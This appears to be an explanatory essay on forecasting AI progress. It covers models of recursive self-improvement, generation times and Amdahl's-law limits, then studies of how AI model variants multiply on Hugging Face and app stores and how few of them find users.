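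Forethought had answered the general objection a few months earlier. More efficient software reduces the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. AI researchers could fix errors before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and concentrate on methods that need little computing, such as better prompts and tools. They could also learn about large models from small ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

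The argument that more efficient algorithms allow more experiments fails if experiments have to grow with the largest models. A more efficient algorithm lets a company train a larger model on the same chips, so the experiments grow too and their number stays the same. Learning from small models is more promising, but the method would have to keep improving. If researchers could always predict how a large model would behave from one a thousandth of its size, they could run 1,000 times as many experiments, but that number would not grow as software improved.

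Chan and colleagues consider this question unsettled, and more of the same company data probably won't settle it, but experiments might. A laboratory could randomly assign computing budgets to research teams and compare their progress. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ. Until somebody runs one, the alternative is to ask researchers. In interviews for AI 2027, they guessed that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow their progress by 40%. If they are right, research depends surprisingly little on computing power, but people may misjudge how they would work under conditions they have never faced.

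### Why growth to infinity needs ever shorter generations

An improved AI system can't do any research until somebody has built it, but in the growth equation every improvement takes effect at once. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works out what happens when improvements arrive in steps. He defines the generation time as the time one system needs to produce an improved successor and put it to work.

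Solomonoff's explosion depends on each generation of faster AI shortening the time to the next. Suppose that computers double in speed in two years, and that AI researchers running on them then produce the next doubling in one year, the next in six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, by which point there would have been infinitely many doublings. If every doubling took two years instead, there would be only two in four years, and the speed would still be finite.

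Ord proves that the graph has a vertical asymptote only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. If the generation times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum grows without limit, so there is no asymptote however large each improvement is. If they shrink slightly faster than this, there can be an asymptote even if each improvement is smaller than the last.

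Growth can still be extremely fast if there is a minimum generation time. Suppose a system doubles its efficiency each generation, and the first three generations take 6, 3 and 1.5 months. If generation times kept halving, efficiency would be infinite after a year. If no generation can take less than a month (an invented figure), efficiency is 16 times higher after a year and about 65,000 times higher after two. From the fourth generation on, growth is exponential, with efficiency doubling every month.

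Training is one of the main obstacles to shorter generations, since training a leading model can take three months or more. By Amdahl's law, if a generation takes six months and half of that is training, instant research would only double the pace. Forethought answers that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. A 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and leave a 10-fold gain for improving the model. When Forethought added this to its forecast, the results hardly changed.

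Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero, though he expects AI to shorten them considerably. Forethought's forecast is compatible with this view because it covers a limited number of years of progress and so doesn't depend on generation times reaching zero. But Ord's result means the growth equation can't be used to predict a date for infinite progress.

He also shows that accelerating growth is a poor warning sign of an asymptote. If some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after that, and so on, it would grow very fast but still be finite at every date. Yet many people who saw the first three months would suspect that it was heading for infinity.

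Ord's other objection is that a rise in A, the efficiency of software, means more AI researchers on the same chips, but not necessarily cleverer ones. He calls this a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards the models as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But nobody knows how to convert intelligence into a number of researchers. Chan and colleagues point out that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If so, a model that counts copies could overestimate the progress from running more copies and underestimate the progress from making them smarter.

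### What the laboratories measure now

In March 2026, by Anthropic's own count, AI systems completed 1% of its research and development work with only broad human supervision. By August, Chan and colleagues report, the figure was 26%. The resulting speed-up depends on how much time that work used to take. If it had taken 26% of the company's time and now took none, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times. By the same formula, if 5% of research still depended on people working at human speed, research could never go more than 20 times faster.

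Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues studied the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, which they define as AI progress that speeds up without any growth in human labour or computing power, in *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (July 2026). Chan and colleagues cite the paper as finding that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed, although newer systems are probably getting close. That assessment comes from a small group of people. Whitfill co-wrote three of the studies discussed here, including Cunningham's, and Chan's co-authors include both researchers who wrote Forethought's paper on the returns to research.

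Outside measurements are harder to interpret. METR's estimate of the length of task that AI systems can complete doubled about every seven months at first, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. AI's help with research could be one reason for the faster doubling, but companies were also spending far more on chips. Ord adds that this measure could rise to infinity because a system stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test, even if it was no better than a person at anything else.

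Better evidence would have to come from the companies. Chan and colleagues want them to report how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers, which would help estimate the returns. Ord suggests they also report their generation times.

For now, this loop doesn't need a separate factor, because the yearly software gain of about 3 times already includes any help from AI. If AI systems take over all the research, six years of software progress in one year is a reasonable central assumption, given Forethought's forecast. At a factor of 3 per year, that would multiply throughput by 3⁶, or about 730. This result is very sensitive to the yearly factor, since a factor of 1.5 would give only about 11.

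The ten-hour task would benefit much less. If the whole factor of 730 came from a smaller model, the square-root rule suggests that model would generate tokens about 27 times as fast. The six hours of generation would shrink to about 13 minutes, but the task would still take more than four hours if the time spent on tests, tools and waiting stayed the same.

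## How AI variants multiply, and how many get used

The growth equation treats AI researchers as interchangeable copies, but a successful program would also spread as variants, because people would adapt it to their own purposes. Making a variant of a language model now costs very little, and by mid-2025 developers had published almost two million AI models on one website. Yet most of the fine-tuned models with a known ancestry come from a small number of parent models, and a sharp rise in new apps has not led people to use them more.

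### What it costs to make a variant

The smallest change to a model is a new prompt (written instructions) or a new set of tools, which leaves its weights unchanged. Compressing a model changes nearly every weight, but only by rounding it. Fine-tuning trains the model further, adjusting its weights to fit new examples. One form of fine-tuning uses less computation by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on called an adapter. Merging combines two models, for instance by averaging each pair of corresponding weights. The largest change is to train a new model from scratch.

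Figures from the earlier sections give a rough idea of the costs. At six operations per weight for each token, fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes

6 × 8 billion × 10 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

Training an existing model on 10 million tokens takes 20 minutes on an H100 running at 40% of its peak, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At $5.97 per hour, this costs $2. Training a new model of the same size on 15 trillion tokens takes 1.5 million times as long because it uses that many times as many tokens.

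| Variant of a model with 8 billion weights | What changes | Time | Cost of computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New prompt or tools | no weights | minutes to days of writing | almost nothing |
| Compressed weights | nearly every weight, by rounding | minutes to hours | a few dollars |
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | some or all weights | 20 minutes on one chip | $2 |
| Merging two models | each weight becomes a mixture of two | minutes | almost nothing |
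| New model, 15 trillion tokens | everything | three weeks on 1,000 chips | $3 million |

The times and costs for prompts, compression and merging are rough guesses. None of the costs include collecting good training examples or testing the result. Larger models cost more in every row.

The size of a change in the weights doesn't always match the size of the change in behavior. A prompt can turn a translator into a code reviewer without changing any weights, as in Sumner's rewrite of Bun, where some copies of Claude wrote code and others looked for mistakes. Compression changes almost every weight but is meant to preserve behavior. Merging also produces limited novelty, because most merges happen within a family. Averaging only makes sense if both models have the same layout, and it usually works only if they share an ancestor.

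### Many types, many services or many copies

Gill Pratt, a former manager of robotics programs at the US defense research agency DARPA, expected a wide variety of machines. *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?* (Pratt, 2015) compares the state of robotics to a period about half a billion years ago when animal life diversified rapidly. One theory is that the evolution of vision triggered this by making animals much better at hunting and finding mates. Pratt thought that cheap computing, storage and communications could do something similar for robots, with help from two newer technologies. As Discover's *What a Robot 'Cambrian Explosion' Means* explains, robots could share their experiences over the internet, and deep learning would let them generalize from those experiences.

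The analogy is weak where it involves robots sharing what they learn. An animal with better eyes couldn't pass them on to a competing species, so different species had to find their own solutions. If every robot can download what the best robot has learned, robots have less reason to have different kinds of brain, even if their bodies differ. Pratt's argument seems to support more capable robots in more kinds of work better than a great diversity of minds.

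Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected many specialised AI services. He argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) that people want AI to do particular things, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no single service needs every ability. A translation service, for example, doesn't need to be able to develop new AI systems. Developing new services would itself be a service, so the range could keep growing until it covered almost everything people wanted.

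However, Drexler's translation example suggests why a few general models might handle most tasks. He writes that a translator could get better by knowing about psychology, history, chemistry and engineering. A system that knows all that is close to being a general model. Drexler deliberately describes services by what they do, leaving open how engineers build them, so a thousand services could be a thousand separate models or one model with a thousand prompts.

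In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) imagines that engineers scan human brains and run them as software, which he calls ems. An employer could train one em for a job and then copy it a million times, spreading the training cost over a million workers. Hanson expects very little variety among the people copied, with most wages going to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports that he pictures billions or even trillions of copies in each clan.

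Hanson's reasoning depends on strong competition. If wages fall close to the cost of the hardware, an em that does 10% less work per hour than another can't compensate by accepting much lower pay, because it could no longer cover the rent on its computer. Employers would therefore pick the best clan for each job. He expects this competition to reduce the variety of products as well.

Hanson also assumes that engineers understand brains too poorly to change them in more than a few useful ways. That assumption doesn't hold for language models, since anyone with a few dollars can fine-tune one. But training a competitive model from scratch still costs millions of dollars or more, so his reason for expecting few originals applies to AI companies too. In his scenario, most ems are temporary copies that are deleted after a short task, and companies already run many AI agents this way.

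If Pratt is right, developers should be producing models that differ more and more. Drexler's forecast implies specialised versions that each do a particular job for somebody. On Hanson's view, most activity should concentrate on a few originals, however many versions exist.

### Nearly two million models on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where anyone can publish an AI model for others to download. It had over 300,000 models in August 2023, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) counted 555,755 in March 2024, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found 1.86 million by mid-2025. The total therefore grew by a factor of about 2.6 per year.

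Laufer and his two colleagues used the website's labels to work out how these models were related. Each model's labels include its task, its license, the languages it handles and often its parent, the model it came from. The researchers downloaded the labels for every model and linked each child to its parent to build family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Thirteen of its 18 children were compressed versions, and only two had children of their own.

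Some families have lines of descent nearly 40 generations long, but developers usually fine-tune an original model rather than somebody else's version of it. The study counts 191,072 links between a parent and a fine-tuned child, and 40,922 chains that include a grandparent, so about four fifths of the fine-tuned models came directly from a model with no recorded fine-tuning parent.

The same counts show how much fine-tuned models rely on a few originals. The study found about 120 million pairs of siblings, meaning fine-tuned models with the same parent. There would be as many pairs if all the fine-tuned models came from 152 parents with about 1,250 children each. Actual family sizes vary enormously, but the overall concentration is the same. This supports Hanson's forecast more than the total of 1.86 million would suggest, though it measures which parents developers chose and doesn't directly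 measure what people used.

#### How children differ from their parents

To compare two models, Laufer and colleagues measured how far their labels overlapped, giving more weight to unusual labels. They also calculated how often particular traits changed between parent and child:

change = 1 − (values that both have ÷ values that either has)

If the parent handles English, French and German, and the child handles French, German and Spanish, they share two of the four languages, so the change is one half. For traits with a single value, the change is either 0 or 1. The license changed in 15% of cases and the task in 23%.

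Siblings were more alike than parent and child, so children of the same parent must tend to change in the same ways. If each child had changed a random tenth of its parent's labels, two siblings would differ in about a fifth of their labels, roughly twice as much as either differed from the parent. Parents often list many languages, while their children list one or a few, usually including English. Children also tend to have more permissive licenses than their parents, in some cases probably in breach of the parent's terms.

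This seems to count against Pratt's forecast, since versions that all change in the same direction don't become very diverse. It fits Drexler's view better, because a model that goes from many languages to one is specialising, and nearly a quarter of the child models have a different task from their parent models.

Both conclusions depend on labels that developers wrote or that software filled in for them. About 30% of the descendants have a description marked as automatically generated, and some of the resemblance between siblings may come from developers using the same tools. The study didn't compare the models' weights or their answers. Two models with identical labels could behave very differently, and a developer can change a label without changing the model.

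The family trees are incomplete too. Many developers don't record a model's parent, and the study treats different sizes of the same company's model as separate families. For example, it counts two of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion weights, as unrelated although they belong to the same series. The true number of independent origins is probably smaller than the trees show.

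#### Growth and popularity

The ten largest families each grew along an S-curve, slowly at first, then rapidly, before leveling off. One likely reason they leveled off is that developers moved to a newer parent. Developers may also have run out of useful versions to make, and the curves don't distinguish between these explanations.

A model's number of children is a poor guide to how much it gets used. FLUX.1-dev, which generates images, had the most children, but the most downloaded model was one from Falconsai that detects explicit images. This gives Drexler some support, since the Falconsai model is narrow, but downloads are a crude measure of use. One company may download a model thousands of times as its servers restart, while another downloads it once and serves a million people. Laufer and colleagues also don't report what share of all downloads goes to the top models.

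### More apps, but no more use

Software is a better test of whether more variety leads to more use, because app stores publish both the number of new products and some measure of their audience. AI has also made software much cheaper to write, so software shows what happens when making a new version is no longer the main difficulty.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compared what happened to the two afterwards.

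Developers who used the full range of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of related changes) and wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. But they worked on only 50% more projects and made 30% more releases (finished versions for others to use). Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers didn't estimate how the agents that work alone affected releases, because those agents can't publish software themselves.

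The gain shrinks at each stage because people still have to review, combine and publish the code. Demirer and colleagues describe this with a formula. If one stage produces A times as much as before, the next stage produces

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

times as much. Here θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output, and ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ measures how easily that output can replace human effort. The results for autocomplete fit best with θ at 0.75 and σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. With those values, even an infinite amount of code would raise output at the next stage by only 59%. There are five such steps between writing lines and releasing a product, and by the last one the gain is down to about 9%.

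Autocomplete, which helps only with writing code, in fact raised releases by 10%. Agents have done better because they also help with later stages, so the limit should rise as they take over more of the process. The researchers call their formula highly stylised, and it assumes that every stage has the same values. But it leads to the same conclusion as Amdahl's law, and having five steps in a row makes the result much worse.

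The estimates for individual developers also don't measure growth in all software. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used a program that recognises AI-written code to estimate that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this raised code contributions by only 3.6%. Demirer and colleagues' estimates may be higher partly because they follow people who adopted the tools, including recent agents. The *Who is using AI to code?* dataset also suggests that programmers who use AI may move into new areas of software more readily, which would add some variety.

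#### What happened in the app stores

More new products have reached the three largest stores in the study, though early use of them hasn't grown:

| Store | New products per month, earlier | New products per month, 2026 | Share with a very small audience after three months | Early use of all new products together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | about 100,000 | rose from 79% to 86% (under 10 ratings) | flat |
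| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025) | about 60,000 | rose slightly (up to 100 downloads) | flat |
| Chrome Web Store | 5,000 (2023) | about 13,000 | rose from 18% to 31% (under 10 downloads) | falling, as it was before |

Apple doesn't publish downloads, so the researchers measured use of its apps by counting ratings. They conclude that most of the extra apps haven't found users, and that better matches between people and apps can't explain the flat total, because well-matched apps would have collected at least a few ratings.

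That last step seems too strong. If Apple's store gets 40,000 new apps in a month and 21% reach ten ratings, 8,400 apps have a modest audience. If it gets 100,000 and 14% reach ten ratings, the number is 14,000. These figures don't all come from the same months, so this is only an illustration. But the number of apps with some users may have grown by two thirds even though total ratings didn't grow. People would then have somewhat more choice, and the average successful app would have fewer users.

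The data also include barely a year of apps from the period of AI agents, and new products can take longer than three months to find users. A long list of niche products can be worth something, as it was with books. Reimers and Waldfogel, cited by Demirer and colleagues, found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025. Average quality fell, but the additional books had some value to readers.

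Custom assistants are even easier to make than apps. When OpenAI opened a store for them in January 2024, it said users had already created more than 3 million custom versions of ChatGPT. Most of these consist of a prompt, perhaps with files and tools attached. The total counts an assistant that somebody tried once the same as one with a million users, so it shows how easy these variants are to make rather than how useful they are.

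### Why few variants find many users

People have a limited amount of time to try new things. If 2.5 times as many apps share the same total use, the average app gets 40% as much. Search results and recommendations can make the split more unequal, because they tend to favor products that are already popular. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are worse or whether users never come across them.

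Testing is a more serious obstacle for AI variants, because a fluent answer doesn't show that a model is reliable. Suppose a company has an agent that completes the ten-hour task 80% of the time and wants to know whether a new prompt raises this to 85%. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, it needs about 900 attempts with each version. Each attempt uses about 1.2 million tokens, which cost around $72 at the earlier price for a leading model. Comparing the two prompts therefore costs about $130,000, even though the new one took only a few minutes to write.

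A company could use fewer attempts, but which version looks best would then depend on luck. If it tested 1,000 versions, all exactly as good as the original, with 100 attempts each, the best would probably score about 92%. A company that adopted this version would expect a big improvement and get none. So having more variants makes careful testing more important as well as more expensive.

Safety checks have the same problem. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* looked for models that attackers could exploit, but downloading all 555,755 models would have taken too much computing, so the study covered only the 4,023 most popular, less than 1% of the total. A careful user therefore has reason to prefer a model that many others have already examined. A parent model's description is also, on average, about twice as long as its child's.

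Signs of trustworthiness seem to affect how much a model gets used. On Hugging Face, models with a DOI, a permanent identifier like those given to scientific papers, get 29 times as many downloads as models without one. Laufer and colleagues suggest that a DOI may make a model more visible and trusted, but also that people may just prefer models that are already popular and well documented, so adding a DOI to an obscure model probably wouldn't increase its downloads 29-fold.

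#### Sharing hardware

By Dean's round numbers, serving 256 users in one batch cuts the energy for each user's text by a factor of about 200. If those users each had their own fine-tuned model, they couldn't share a batch and would lose that saving. The $2 for fine-tuning a small model is therefore a small part of the total cost of owning and running it. The owner needs either enough users to fill a batch or a reason to pay for underused chips.

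Prompts avoid this problem, since users with different prompts can share a batch. Adapters avoid most of it, because the operator can share the main weights across customers and add each customer's small adapter separately. This gives companies a strong reason to offer many services on top of a few models. Only about 6% of the models on Hugging Face run through the website's own service, and anyone who wants to use another has to find a computer to run it on.

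#### Replacement by the next general model

A specialised model also has to stay ahead of general models that keep improving. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's score on insurance claims from 80 to 85, and new general models gain ten points per year on the same work. The specialised model loses its lead after six months. Its owner can fine-tune the new general model cheaply, but must then repeat the testing.

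Some variants will stay useful even as general models improve. A general model can't learn a company's private records from public text, and a small model that detects explicit images cheaply may be good enough for years. A variant is at risk if it only makes a model somewhat better at something the next model will do well anyway. That probably includes many fine-tuned models and custom assistants, though nobody has tracked how long they stay in use.

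### Concentration on the web and among models

Use of internet services can be highly concentrated even when alternatives are free. Google has handled about nine in ten of the world's web searches for most of the past two decades, although users can switch to a competitor in seconds. A search engine is expensive to build but cheap to offer to one more person, so the company with the most users can afford the best product. Habit and agreements that make Google the default also help it keep its share.

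Language models have similar costs, and the company with the most users can also fill its batches most easily. But some customers can switch more easily. A software company that pays per token can often change models by editing a few lines of code, and it will do so if another model is cheaper or better. Market shares may therefore change faster than in search, while the number of models with a large share stays small.

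Visits to websites roughly follow Zipf's law, by which the second most popular site gets half as many visits as the first, the third gets a third as many, and so on. Nobody has shown that the use of AI models follows the same rule, but if it did, the top 1,000 of 1.86 million models would get half of all use. Doubling the number of models would reduce their share only to about 48%. A forecaster therefore can't conclude much about what people use from a doubling in the number of variants.

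Concentration is also higher among the platforms that distribute apps and models. The 100,000 new iPhone apps per month all go through one company's store, and *Moderating Model Marketplaces* describes Hugging Face as a potential chokepoint for AI policy. If a single company can remove a model or change the rules for publishing, the models on its site are less independent than one would expect from their number.

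### Near-duplicates and shared faults

The total number of variants on Hugging Face is a poor measure of variety. It can overstate variety because it counts a compressed copy the same as a new model that took months to train. Most of Granite's variants were compressed versions of the same program, and a user might not notice any difference between them. The total can also understate variety because it leaves out prompts and the fine-tuned models that companies keep private.

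Variants with the same parent may also share its faults. That could weaken one of the main benefits Drexler expects from diversity, that independent AI systems can check each other's work. Suppose five versions of an agent each complete ten-hour tasks half the time, and somebody can recognise a correct result. If their failures are independent, all five fail on about 3% of tasks. If they always fail on the same tasks, all five fail on half of them, so running the four extra versions wastes money.

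Real variants will be somewhere in between. The small student model described earlier tended to fail on the same tasks in both of its attempts, which used identical weights. Fine-tuned variants of the same model should be a little more independent, and models from different companies more so, though even those were trained on much of the same text. A company that wants reliable checks should measure how often its models fail together, since it can't infer this from their names or lineage.

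### The factor for variants

A forecaster can assume that the number of published models will grow by a factor of 2 to 3 per year, in line with Hugging Face's record from 2023 to 2025. For the number of variants with even a modest audience, a factor of 1 to 1.7 per year is more reasonable. The 1.7 figure comes from the rough calculation for Apple's store, so it is only a guide. Neither range applies to the total amount of AI work.

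Variants and copies run on the same chips, so multiplying the number of copies by the number of variants would count the same hardware more than once. A developer's chips can finish about the same number of ten-hour tasks per day whether one model does them all or a thousand variants share them. If each variant has its own weights and too few users to fill a batch, the chips will finish fewer tasks.
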